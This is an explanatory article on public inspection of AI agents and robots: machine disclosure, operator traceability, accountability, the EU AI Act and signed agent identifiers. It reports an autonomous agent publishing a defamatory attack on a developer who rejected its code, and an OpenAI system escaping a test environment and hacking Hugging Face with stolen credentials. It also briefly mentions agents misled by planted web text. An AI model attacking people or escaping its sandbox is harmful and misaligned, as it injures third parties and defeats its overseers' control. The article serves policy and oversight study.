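# Public inspection and scrutiny of deployed AI agents and robots

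## What it means to open an AI agent or robot to inspection

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or running code, with limited supervision. A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, either on its own or with a remote person partly steering it. Both now act among people who did not choose them and often know little about them. Inspectability is the degree to which people other than the developer and operator of an agent or robot can find out what it is, who runs it, what it did and how it works. People disagree about how far to increase inspectability, for whom, and what drawbacks to accept in return.

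A traveller can ask ChatGPT Agent, made by the American company OpenAI, to book a trip. The agent uses websites through a browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts, and stops for the traveller's approval before it pays. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products, including this one, from public sources. Its entry conditions roughly distinguish agents from chatbots. A product had to carry out at least three steps with outside tools from a general instruction, handle vague requests, and change things in its surroundings as well as talk about them.

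Delivery carts on the pavement are everyday robots, but a pedestrian cannot tell whether a cart is driving itself or a person is driving it remotely. Serve Robotics runs such carts in several American cities. When one gets stuck, a remote worker looks through its cameras and guides it on, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*. The company's app describes the carts as "autonomous, remotely supervised", though the technology news site 404 Media reports that people still often drive delivery robots from a distance.

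The developer builds the model, agent or robot, the operator puts it to work and can stop it, and the user gives it instructions. One person may fill all three roles, but they are usually split. For example, a business can build an agent on the platform of the software company HubSpot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agent, and that the customers cannot examine the underlying model. So even the parties involved may each know only part of the system.

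### What there is to open, and to whom

"Transparency" can mean disclosing at least four things about an AI agent or robot: that it is a machine, who answers for it, what it did, and how it works inside. A dispute in February 2026 shows how much these can differ. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account belonged to an AI agent, which then published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

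It was fairly clear that Shambaugh was dealing with a machine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the profile carried the crab and shrimp emoji typical of OpenClaw, a program for running one's own agent. It was harder to tell who was responsible for the agent. Shambaugh called it untraceable, and its operator later came forward anonymously.

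Only part of what the agent had done was public. Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to reconstruct 59 hours of activity. It continued at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack eight hours in, which suggested that nobody was typing. He had no other logs, so in a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), he could only give odds: 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. As for the agent's inner workings, the operator released a file of instructions that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an order not to stand down, but no outsider could confirm that the file was complete or genuine. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity.

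How open a system is to inspection depends on who is inspecting it as well as on what they can see. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each of five groups: users, the public together with bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers. For the general public, the lowest passing grade requires the machine to identify itself as a machine. For accident investigators, it requires a device that records the events around a crash. A high grade for one group does not imply a high grade for any other.

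A coarser division suits this dispute better: the person who encounters the machine, the investigator who arrives after harm, the independent examiner (an auditor, researcher or official whom neither developer nor operator controls), and the public at large. Bystanders are separate from the public because someone at a bus stop wants to know about the robot in front of them, while a city's residents want to know about the fleet.

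Chicago had that second problem after delivery robots crashed into two bus shelters in one week. Officials had a channel for information, since the companies' permits require them to report injuries to the city, according to CBS News. Yet an alderman told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that he doubted there was always "an accurate accounting of the impacts". Residents wanted a channel too, and one petitioned to pause the trial until a public hearing, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab.

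The main proposals differ in which parts of this grid they would open:

| | Person who meets it | Investigator | Independent examiner | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **That it is a machine** | Notice at first contact | Marker on messages and payments | – | Counts of agents in use |
| **Who answers for it** | Label, plate or identifier | Registry entry with the operator's name | – | Open registry |
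| **What it did** | Explanation on request | Activity log or event recorder | Samples of logs | Injury and incident reports |
| **How it works inside** | User manual | Recorded reasons for decisions | Source code, training data, tests | Published safety results |

A law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI opens only the top left cell of the grid. Even if a registry for officials and a public registry hold the same facts, people can sensibly favour one and oppose the other.

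Access can also be partial. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes between totals, records without names, and records with names. It would also allow rules that grant access to every record, or only to particular records for which the requester shows a compelling reason. It argues that each party should get only what it needs for a legitimate purpose.

### Inspection and accountability

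Shambaugh called for rules on AI identification, traceable ownership and operator liability, which platforms would have to enforce. Liability belongs among them because identifying the person who ran the agent would not, by itself, have had any consequences for that person.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines a party as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the party's actions, discuss it with the party, and impose sanctions. This definition draws heavily on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes Bovens's version, in which the forum may be one person, an organisation or the general public, and the duty to answer may be formal or informal.

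Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," and illustrates this with Magna Carta. Under clause 61, any four of twenty-five elected barons could take a grievance to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might". Without the threat of force, the barons would have had only a right to ask questions.

Not everyone uses the word "accountability" so strictly. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Still, the sequence of information, debate and judgment recurs across the fields the paper surveys. The paper also extends the possible consequences beyond punishment, so that a forum can demand that someone correct the error, compensate the victim or prevent a recurrence. All of this requires a person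 or company to answer to the forum, since fining software achieves nothing. Kun therefore has the forum question a responsible party behind the AI.

Inspection provides information, the first of Kun's three parts. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The company's disclosure made the essential facts public well before any consequences were settled. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) cites legal experts who thought a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because nothing showed that anyone had designed the models to hack. Lawsuits remained possible.

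However, the other parts work poorly without the first. Kun describes how the Houston, Texas, school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software calculated the scores, so there was little to discuss. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district began using the algorithm.

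### How openness might prevent abuse

Openness can protect people by four routes, and each has its own weak point.

Operators who expect a bad verdict change their plans in advance, an effect that Bovens thought was common among officials. This deterrence works only on operators who can be found and have something to lose. The person behind crabby-rathbun ran the agent from separate accounts on an isolated machine, and Shambaugh still does not name them.

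People can also refuse to deal with an agent before it does any harm. A customer who learns that the caller is a machine can hang up, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a website could turn away agents that lack a security guarantee. But a pedestrian cannot refuse a robot already on the pavement, and refusing can itself provoke harm, as it did when Shambaugh's refusal set off the attack.

Detection depends on someone reading the traces a machine leaves. In an example from Chan and colleagues, members of the public report an agent that runs financial scams. A regulator looks up the identifier on its transactions and asks the company that serves the agent to investigate or shut it down. Correction requires someone able and willing to change the machine. Outside auditors who examined pymetrics' hiring software in 2020 agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any faults before they published,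 and Kun considers the case a good example of accountability. Crabby-rathbun's operator was also able to change the agent, but left it running for six days after the attack and, by their own account, told it only to "act more professional".

How much these routes help depends on who commits the abuse. If an operator uses a machine to defraud or harass other people, all four apply, provided someone can trace the operator.

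Hijacking by an outsider is harder to address through inspection. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He extracted the security token that proved he owned it, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn up floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead. An accurate label naming the maker would not have helped, but an examiner with access to the servers might have caught the flaw. However, Winfield and colleagues concede that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence, so the details that help an examiner can also help an intruder if they spread.

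The remaining danger is that a government or company uses machines against the public. Serve gave Los Angeles police camera footage from a delivery robot under a subpoena, months after emailing them video without one. Handing over the evidence may have been proper, and the case ended in a conviction. But people who walked past the robot had no way of knowing where its footage went, and 404 Media learned of the exchange only through a public records request. Openness could expose this kind of abuse, but it could also make it worse. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's errands, records about agents also become records about their users, which a government could use for surveillance.

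### Where the positions divide

The least demanding position is that people should know when they are dealing with a machine and who is responsible for it. Some would go further and give every software agent an identifier that others can verify. The equivalent for robots is a visible mark and an entry in a registry. Others care most about keeping records so that investigators can reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong. Those who distrust a company's account of its own product want independent outsiders to examine the product. Separately, some want the public to be able to scrutinize machines that the state uses.

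Opponents of compulsory openness reply that it exposes users, helps attackers and burdens honest people, while people with bad intentions ignore it. Supporters of liability would focus less on what outsiders can see and more on making whoever is responsible pay for the damage. The entrepreneur Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato argue for "permissionless innovation", in which developers release AI without asking permission and adjust it in response to customers' reactions. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons that they may leave England if he plunders too much.

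Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions, whether operators disclose information voluntarily and whether disclosure changes anyone's behaviour. On the first, Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and found no documentation for 21 of them that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. They also found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. They read documents and did not test behaviour, so some products may disclose that they are AI without documenting it. On the second, if customers and companies act as they did before, even a small loss of privacy or security is hard to justify, but if they act differently, the missing information is an argument for making disclosure mandatory.

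## The case for telling people that they face a machine and who answers for it

The most modest position would require those who build and run AI agents and robots to disclose that these are machines and who answers for them. A company that runs a machine knows both facts and can state them without giving away source code or trade secrets. People who deal with the machine often cannot discover either fact, yet they need both to decide how far to trust a caller, whether an argument is worth having, and where to send a complaint. If a company hides either fact because people would act differently if they knew it, the company is profiting from their ignorance, and its wish for secrecy is a reason to require disclosure.

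Telling people that they face a machine and telling them who answers for it protect against different wrongs. People who mistake a machine for a person may trust it, pity it or misjudge what it will do next. Even if they know it is a machine, they may have nobody to complain to unless they also know who is responsible for it.

### Mistaking a machine for a person

In September 2010 two British research councils held a retreat at which people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drew up five rules for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules, which first appeared online in 2011. Unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, they address the people who design, sell and use robots, because the drafters regarded a robot as a tool that can never itself be responsible. Under the fourth rule, robots must not be designed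 to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and their "machine nature should be transparent".

The drafters had in mind manufacturers who exploit an owner's attachment to a robot. A robot toy can comfort somebody who is unable to keep a pet, but once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer can claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. The argument rests only on the premises that people grow attached to machines that appear to feel and that the seller designs that appearance. The drafters thought the illusion itself permissible, and sometimes desirable, as long as anyone who owns or meets the robot can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. They found this the hardest rule to word, and they left open whether a bar code or a public database should provide the information.

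Bryson (2017) later argued in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that nobody should deceive users about robots' capacities or moral status. A label identifying a robot as a machine is not enough to meet this standard, since the owner of a robot pet may know that it is a machine and still believe that it suffers.

Letting people check whether they face a machine protects only those who already suspect something, so Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a law that would give people notice without their having to ask. Designers should make an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test for machine intelligence a computer passes by seeming human, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front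 of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh grants that the old law restricted cars more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. But he agrees with its premise that the public has a right to a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology, and he accepts that society might one day repeal his law too.

Walsh is most concerned about mistaken expectations, which can do damage even if nobody intended to deceive. He suggests that a driver who knows the car ahead is autonomous can assume in fog that its radar detects a clear road, and need not leave extra room in case it brakes. The same driver would expect it to slow down at a diversion while it works out the route. He proposes marking autonomous cars with distinctive plates or a flashing magenta light. His driving examples assume that autonomous cars behave as well as he supposes and that drivers read the signal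 correctly. A driver who followed more closely because of a number plate would be in danger if either assumption were wrong. Walsh also cites a near-accident in June 2015, when a Google car apparently cut off a car from the supplier Delphi. That supports his further idea that such cars should broadcast their location and intentions, but a plate would have done little to help the Delphi car.

Online poker is a better example for his argument. A bot never tires and computes the odds exactly, so the game is unfair to a human player who doesn't know they are facing one. His law would also apply between machines, so a bot sent to negotiate for a car should learn whether the dealer is a bot too. Walsh admitted that the law has drawbacks, since robots that pass for human might make better companions for the elderly. But he worried about where the technology was heading. When he asked Apple's assistant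 Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Few adults would have believed that Siri was human, but his five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and he was not sure she understood that the answers came from a smartphone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the harm would spread well beyond the person who is fooled. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the main passages of his 2023 article for The Atlantic, in which he called machines that pass for people online "counterfeit people". The term compares them to counterfeit money, which cheats whoever ends up holding it and, when there is enough of it, makes everyone doubt real money. Dennett argued that even if people learn to expose the fakes, the damage to trust will be enormous. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so whoever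 can fill public debate with persuasive fakes can steer that consent, or exhaust people until they stop paying attention. He added that counterfeit people are weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He concluded that the law should forbid both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others.

Dennett also took his remedy from banknotes, many of which carry a pattern called the EURion constellation that copying equipment can detect. He wanted AI developers to build in a similar watermark, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that interrupts a fake with a warning. He also wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the watermark, and liability for developers whose products others misuse. Unlike Walsh's scheme, this one does not rely on the honesty of whoever runs the machine. But anyone with a suitable computer can run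 an openly available model and leave the watermark out, whereas a central bank controls the printing of its notes. Three years later, Marcus took up Dennett's call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, writing that anybody's appearance could by then be faked for almost nothing.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett had contradicted himself. He had earlier argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict its behaviour. One reader therefore asked what he could say to somebody who finds it useful to treat a counterfeit person as real. Another replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. The case for a ban hardly depends on who is right, because people can be misled about whom they are dealing with regardless of what goes on inside the machine.

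### Finding the person behind the machine

In their fifth rule, the UK drafters separately said that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. They thought robots should be treated like cars, whose keepers the British state registers, rather than like dogs and cats, whose owners it does not. Somebody has to be able to stop a robot that is causing harm, and the people it has harmed may want compensation. The register gives an injured person "a place to start", but Boden and colleagues did not suppose that it would settle who was at fault. A designer and a user may share the blame, and the law already has ways to divide it. The argument therefore holds even if responsibility for AI is too complicated to assign to one party, because people would then need to know who the parties are.

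The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues in *The New Laws of Robotics* that AI systems and robots should not "counterfeit humanity" and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. He distrusts talk of robots that are "out of control", because some person or company should be responsible even for those. If every system needed a designated responsible party, he argues, fewer people would start projects that might escape their control. For machines that change as they learn, he would require the original creator to build in limits that record what influenced the machine and prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who disables those limits would take over the responsibility.

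Pasquale wants to curb impunity, and he thinks corporations already enjoy too much of it. In a 2019 interview in The Jakarta Post, *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI*, he complained that the authorities fine companies such as Facebook but "never force any person to give up money" or go to prison. Robots that nobody could attribute to a person or a corporation would make this impunity worse.

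The dispute over the Python library matplotlib in February 2026 shows how much it helps a victim to know that they face a machine and who answers for it. When MJ Rathbun, the agent behind the crabby-rathbun account, published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, he had already worked out that it was a machine. He explained on his blog that he therefore understood he was not dealing with an obsessive human who might wish him physical harm. He was also unusually well prepared. He had experimented with coding agents, had removed his details from data brokers, and had hours to spare that day to write a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. About a quarter of those who commented on the controversy took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

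Shambaugh did not have the operator's name, so he had to investigate. He asked publicly for forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh used this to build his 59-hour record and published the data for others to check. He then asked people who ran agents with the OpenClaw software to check whether this one was theirs, and to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Meanwhile, a comment from the agent's account mentioned guidance from an operator but also said that the agent had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

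The operator eventually came forward anonymously, describing the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether software could contribute to scientific programming on its own. The operator reported telling it to set itself reminders to look for projects, fix bugs and answer comments, and to blog about its work so that the operator could follow it without receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and offered a conditional apology. No single model provider could have given Shambaugh the full story either, because the operator had used several.

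Shambaugh tested the operator's account in a later post on the same blog. The instruction file that the operator released matched a copy the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. The operator's statement contained spelling errors, and its apostrophes were curly while those in the agent's posts were straight, which suggested that a person had written it in a word processor. But Shambaugh had no logs beyond GitHub's, so he could not rule out that the operator had invented the whole account. He also could not tell whether the operator or the agent had written the most combative lines in the file, because the agent could edit it. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared there, and never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he did not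 want a witch hunt.

Within days, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article containing quotations that its reporter had used AI to produce and that Shambaugh had never said. The site admitted this and withdrew the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh cited this as an example of accountability working, since everyone knew whom to be unhappy with. "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" he asked. The two cases are not fully comparable, because a news site depends on its reputation in a way that an anonymous hobbyist does not. Still, Shambaugh was the subject of two false or hostile pieces of AI writing in about a week, and the prompt correction came from the publisher he could identify.

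### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, at first contact at the latest, that it is an AI. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The duty also applies to providers outside the Union if people use the system's output within the Union.

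The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, such as a spoken "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of a call. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is an invisible watermark, the bare word "assistant", or a banner announcing that a website's services use AI. Reminders are likely to be necessary in conversations about money or health and with AI companions. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks, so Siri's reply to Walsh would not be allowed.

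Under one of two exceptions, providers need not give notice where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It accepts a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a robot pet that closely resembles a live animal. Visible mechanical parts make a robot's nature more obvious, so a delivery cart may well need no notice. A pedestrian would still not know whether a distant worker was steering it, because Article 50(1) covers people who mistake a machine for a human, not the reverse. Walsh made the reverse mistake at a self-service checkout. He was explaining how an algorithm might recognise fruit when a friend pointed to a screen behind him that showed a human operator doing it.

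The other exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover systems the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes complaints must still identify itself. Article 50(1) also excludes exchanges purely between machines, which Walsh's law would have included.

A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authorities, whose enforcement powers began on the same day as the duty, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

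Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI agents must reveal whom they act for as well as the fact that they are artificial, although Article 50(1) itself does not require a name. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to disclose itself wherever an interaction is reasonably likely. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) highlighted this treatment of agents.

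It rests on weak legal ground, however. Conventus Law pointed out, when the guidelines were still a draft, that the AI Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding the concept and decided against it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A provider whose agent discloses that it is a machine but names nobody could argue that it has met all the Act's requirements. Even a compliant agent might not name the person a victim most needs to reach. An airline's booking agent acts for the airline, but a shopping agent acts for the shopper, who may understand little about how it works.

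American rules have been narrower. California's bot disclosure law, as passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Users of bots can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot, and need not give a name. Unlike Article 50(1), the law binds the bot's user and depends on that person's intent. It also protects only people, so it does little for a website that unidentified software visits. As their titles indicate, New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), are aimed at automated programs that conceal themselves.

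| Rule | Reveals a machine | Reveals who answers for it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles, rule 4 | Yes, to anyone who checks | No | Voluntary |
| UK principles, rule 5 | No | Yes, for example through a register | Voluntary |
| Turing Red Flag law | Yes, at first contact | No | Proposal |
| Pasquale's fourth law | Indirectly | Creator, controller and owner | Proposal |
| Dennett's watermark | Yes, through a warning on the device | No | Proposal |
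| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, at first contact | No | Binding |
| Commission guidelines on agents | Yes | The person the agent acts for | Non-binding |
| California's 2018 bot law | Yes, in sales and elections | No | Binding |

The binding rules would have done little for Shambaugh even if all of them had been in force in February 2026. California's law would not have applied, because the attack on him was not meant to sell anything or sway a vote, and the account did not hide that it belonged to an AI agent. The Commission lists coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, and open-source agents are not exempt, but the duty falls on whoever provides the agent software. An operator who runs a private copy and deletes the notice from its instructions does not breach Article 50(1), unless the changes are enough to make that person a provider too. Article 50(4) binds those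 who use AI to publish unreviewed text on matters of public interest, but the Act exempts individuals whose activity is purely personal and non-professional, which could well cover a hobbyist's experiment.

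## The case for verifiable identifiers on software agents

A notice that someone is dealing with an AI agent can be false, because anyone can write one. A fraudster can program a bot to introduce itself as an airline's booking assistant, and the customer has no way to check. Even a true notice may not identify the agent precisely enough. Thousands of people may use the same shopping agent, so a shop that knows the product's name still cannot tell which copy placed a fraudulent order. Supporters of verifiable identifiers want each agent to carry a code that outsiders cannot forge and that can be traced to whoever is responsible for the agent.

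### One identifier for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching the identifier to an "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session with one AI system. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker has taken over one of them. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

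Websites already issue codes to software that uses their services, but each code usually identifies a user or device only at that site. If a malfunctioning agent floods a discussion forum with spam, the forum can cancel the agent's code, but the agent can carry on at another forum. With an identifier shared across sites, several forums could report the same agent to the company that runs it, which could then shut it down.

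An identifier is a unique string of characters, and it is useful because of the facts attached to it. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the developer's published description of the system, a database of incidents involving that system, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. A user's name might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure. The attached facts can be wrong even if nobody forged them. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the description it published with the first.

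Websites, users and other agents would receive the identifier while dealing with the agent, and auditors or regulators could obtain it later from records. An investigator might learn the user's name, while a shop might learn only whether the agent's instructions included an attempt to disable its safety rules. However, it is hard to stop anyone who receives a name from passing it on.

All of this depends on preventing three kinds of forgery. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against the first, and digital signatures against the second. To prevent the third, the operator has to tie the identifier to the particular messages the agent sends.

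### How a website checks a signature

Verifiable identifiers already exist in partial form. Web Bot Auth lets automated programs sign their requests to websites, so that a site need not take the sender's word for who it is (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Until now, most sites have recognised such programs by a self-description in text, which anyone can copy, or by their internet addresses, which are often rented from a cloud company. In September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the procedure.

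The operator generates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address. Each time the agent contacts a site, it uses the private key to compute a signature from the site's name, the web address of the public key, and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and saves the key for later visits.

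A successful check shows that someone who holds the key published at a given web address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one web address and set up another. The method is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A site learns nothing from a missing signature, because most requests are unsigned.

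A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which a signer publishes its identity and purpose alongside its keys. The card gives the site a name, but the signer chooses that name. The site would usually learn about a company, not the person using its agent. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group excludes authenticating users, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual because sites could use it to track that person.

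Cancelling a key is slow. If a thief copies the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its web address. Sites that have saved the public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh their copy, and the draft includes no way for the operator to alert them sooner.

### Proving who sent the agent and what it may do

A shop needs to know which company's agent it is dealing with, and it also wants evidence that a customer sent the agent and allowed this purchase. A credential can provide that evidence through a signed statement such as "this agent may buy one ticket for up to €80 before Friday". The shop checks the signature, compares the order with the stated limits, and confirms that nobody has cancelled the permission.

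*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of businesses and public services, recommends these checks but advises against relying on them alone. A hijacked agent will not keep to its permission, and an agent that works through the customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. The briefing therefore advises every service to set its own spending caps, ask the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, and send them a receipt so that they can challenge what an agent did in their name.

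In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a key proves only that somebody possesses it. Someone other than the owner may be operating the agent, and the program using the key may not be the one the owner registered. Their scheme tests for both problems. The agent checks its operator against stored biometric data, so that only its owner can activate it. The owner also registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. The agent's entry links to the owner's entry and contains a short code computed from the agent's program. If anyone alters the program, it will no longer match the code.

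When the agent meets another party, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Without seeing the registered program or its private settings, the other party can check that the program ran. The agent also presents a credential from its owner that states what it may do. In the paper's example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent, and each verifies the other before payment. The buyer does not have to give the merchant a name, because an approved institution checks the buyer's identity once and issues a credential that the buyer can use to prove single facts, such as being over 18.

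Lin and colleagues built a prototype that checks a proof in milliseconds, so verification need not slow the merchant down. But an unaltered agent controlled by its owner can still make a bad purchase. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into ordering the wrong laptop, every proof will still be valid.

### A different code for each shop

If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political party can compare records and discover that they share a customer, even if none of them knows the customer's name. Lin and colleagues' ledger has a similar weakness, because agents whose entries point to the same owner's entry evidently belong to the same person.

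Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers are meant to prevent this. The operator gives each shop a different code for the same user, which it can calculate as

code = hash(shop's web domain, user's account number, operator's secret)

where "hash" is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The same shop receives the same code on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer or block an abusive one. Another shop receives a code that looks unrelated. Neither can work out the account number, but the operator can, and the law could set the conditions under which it must reveal the person's name, such as a court order. OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, already offers pairwise codes for people.

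This privacy makes abuse harder to detect. Chan and colleagues wanted identifiers partly because an agent blocked by one service can move to another, and pairwise codes bring that problem back. If one account defrauds two shops, the shops cannot discover this by comparing codes. Only the operator can connect their complaints, and an operator that earns money from the account has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

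Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, complained in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that a site sees only the agent, not the user behind it. The site could then have to either tolerate one abusive customer or block everyone who shares the agent. Some sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Such a code protects against tracking across sites only if it is different on each site.

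*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way for a site to admit the bots it wants and limit how often they visit, without linking any request to a particular sender. That would suit a site whose only concern is overload, but a shop that had suffered fraud could not identify the sender responsible. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) describes a format that supports both pseudonymous keys and identified signers.

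### Agents that split, merge and multiply

A tail number works because an aircraft cannot become two aircraft. A user can duplicate an agent in seconds, so an identifier scheme needs rules for deciding when a copy counts as a new agent. Chan and colleagues suggest the following:

| What happens | What becomes of the identifier |
|---|---|
| The user reopens a saved session | The session keeps its identifier |
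| The user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both | Each branch gets its own identifier, linked to the original |
| Several instances combine into one system | The new system gets an identifier, linked to those of its parts |
| The user retrains the model on extra data | The identifier's system part changes and links to the old one |

A reopened session keeps its identifier because its history still shapes what it does, so its past incidents remain relevant. Two branches of a session share a history only up to the point where they split. After that, neither normally affects the other, so recording one branch's misconduct against both would be misleading.

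Links between agents' identifiers are most useful when someone uses many agents to commit a single wrong. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several companies, each of which makes scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time here.

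A determined user can also break the links by choosing companies that issue no identifiers or by pasting the contents of an old session into a new one. A program on a home computer that merges the answers of two hosted agents is in effect a third agent, which neither hosting company can see. Companies could look for hidden copies by comparing what the same user typed in different sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an intrusive search may be appropriate only in high-stakes areas.

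### A disputed ticket

Suppose Maya asks a shopping agent to buy one concert ticket for no more than €80. The company that runs the agent issues a credential stating those limits. The agent sends the ticket seller a signed order, the credential, and a code that represents Maya only at this seller. The seller fetches the company's public key, checks the signatures, confirms that the credential permits the order and is still valid, and sends a receipt.

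Maya later finds that the ticket is for the wrong night and tells the seller she never ordered it. The seller forwards the order, the receipt and her code to the company, which looks up the account and session and reads the agent's activity log. The company may find that Maya typed the wrong date, that the agent misread the right one, or that another website had planted text to mislead the agent. If the company refuses to help, the seller at least knows whom to sue, and a court could order the company to name its customer.

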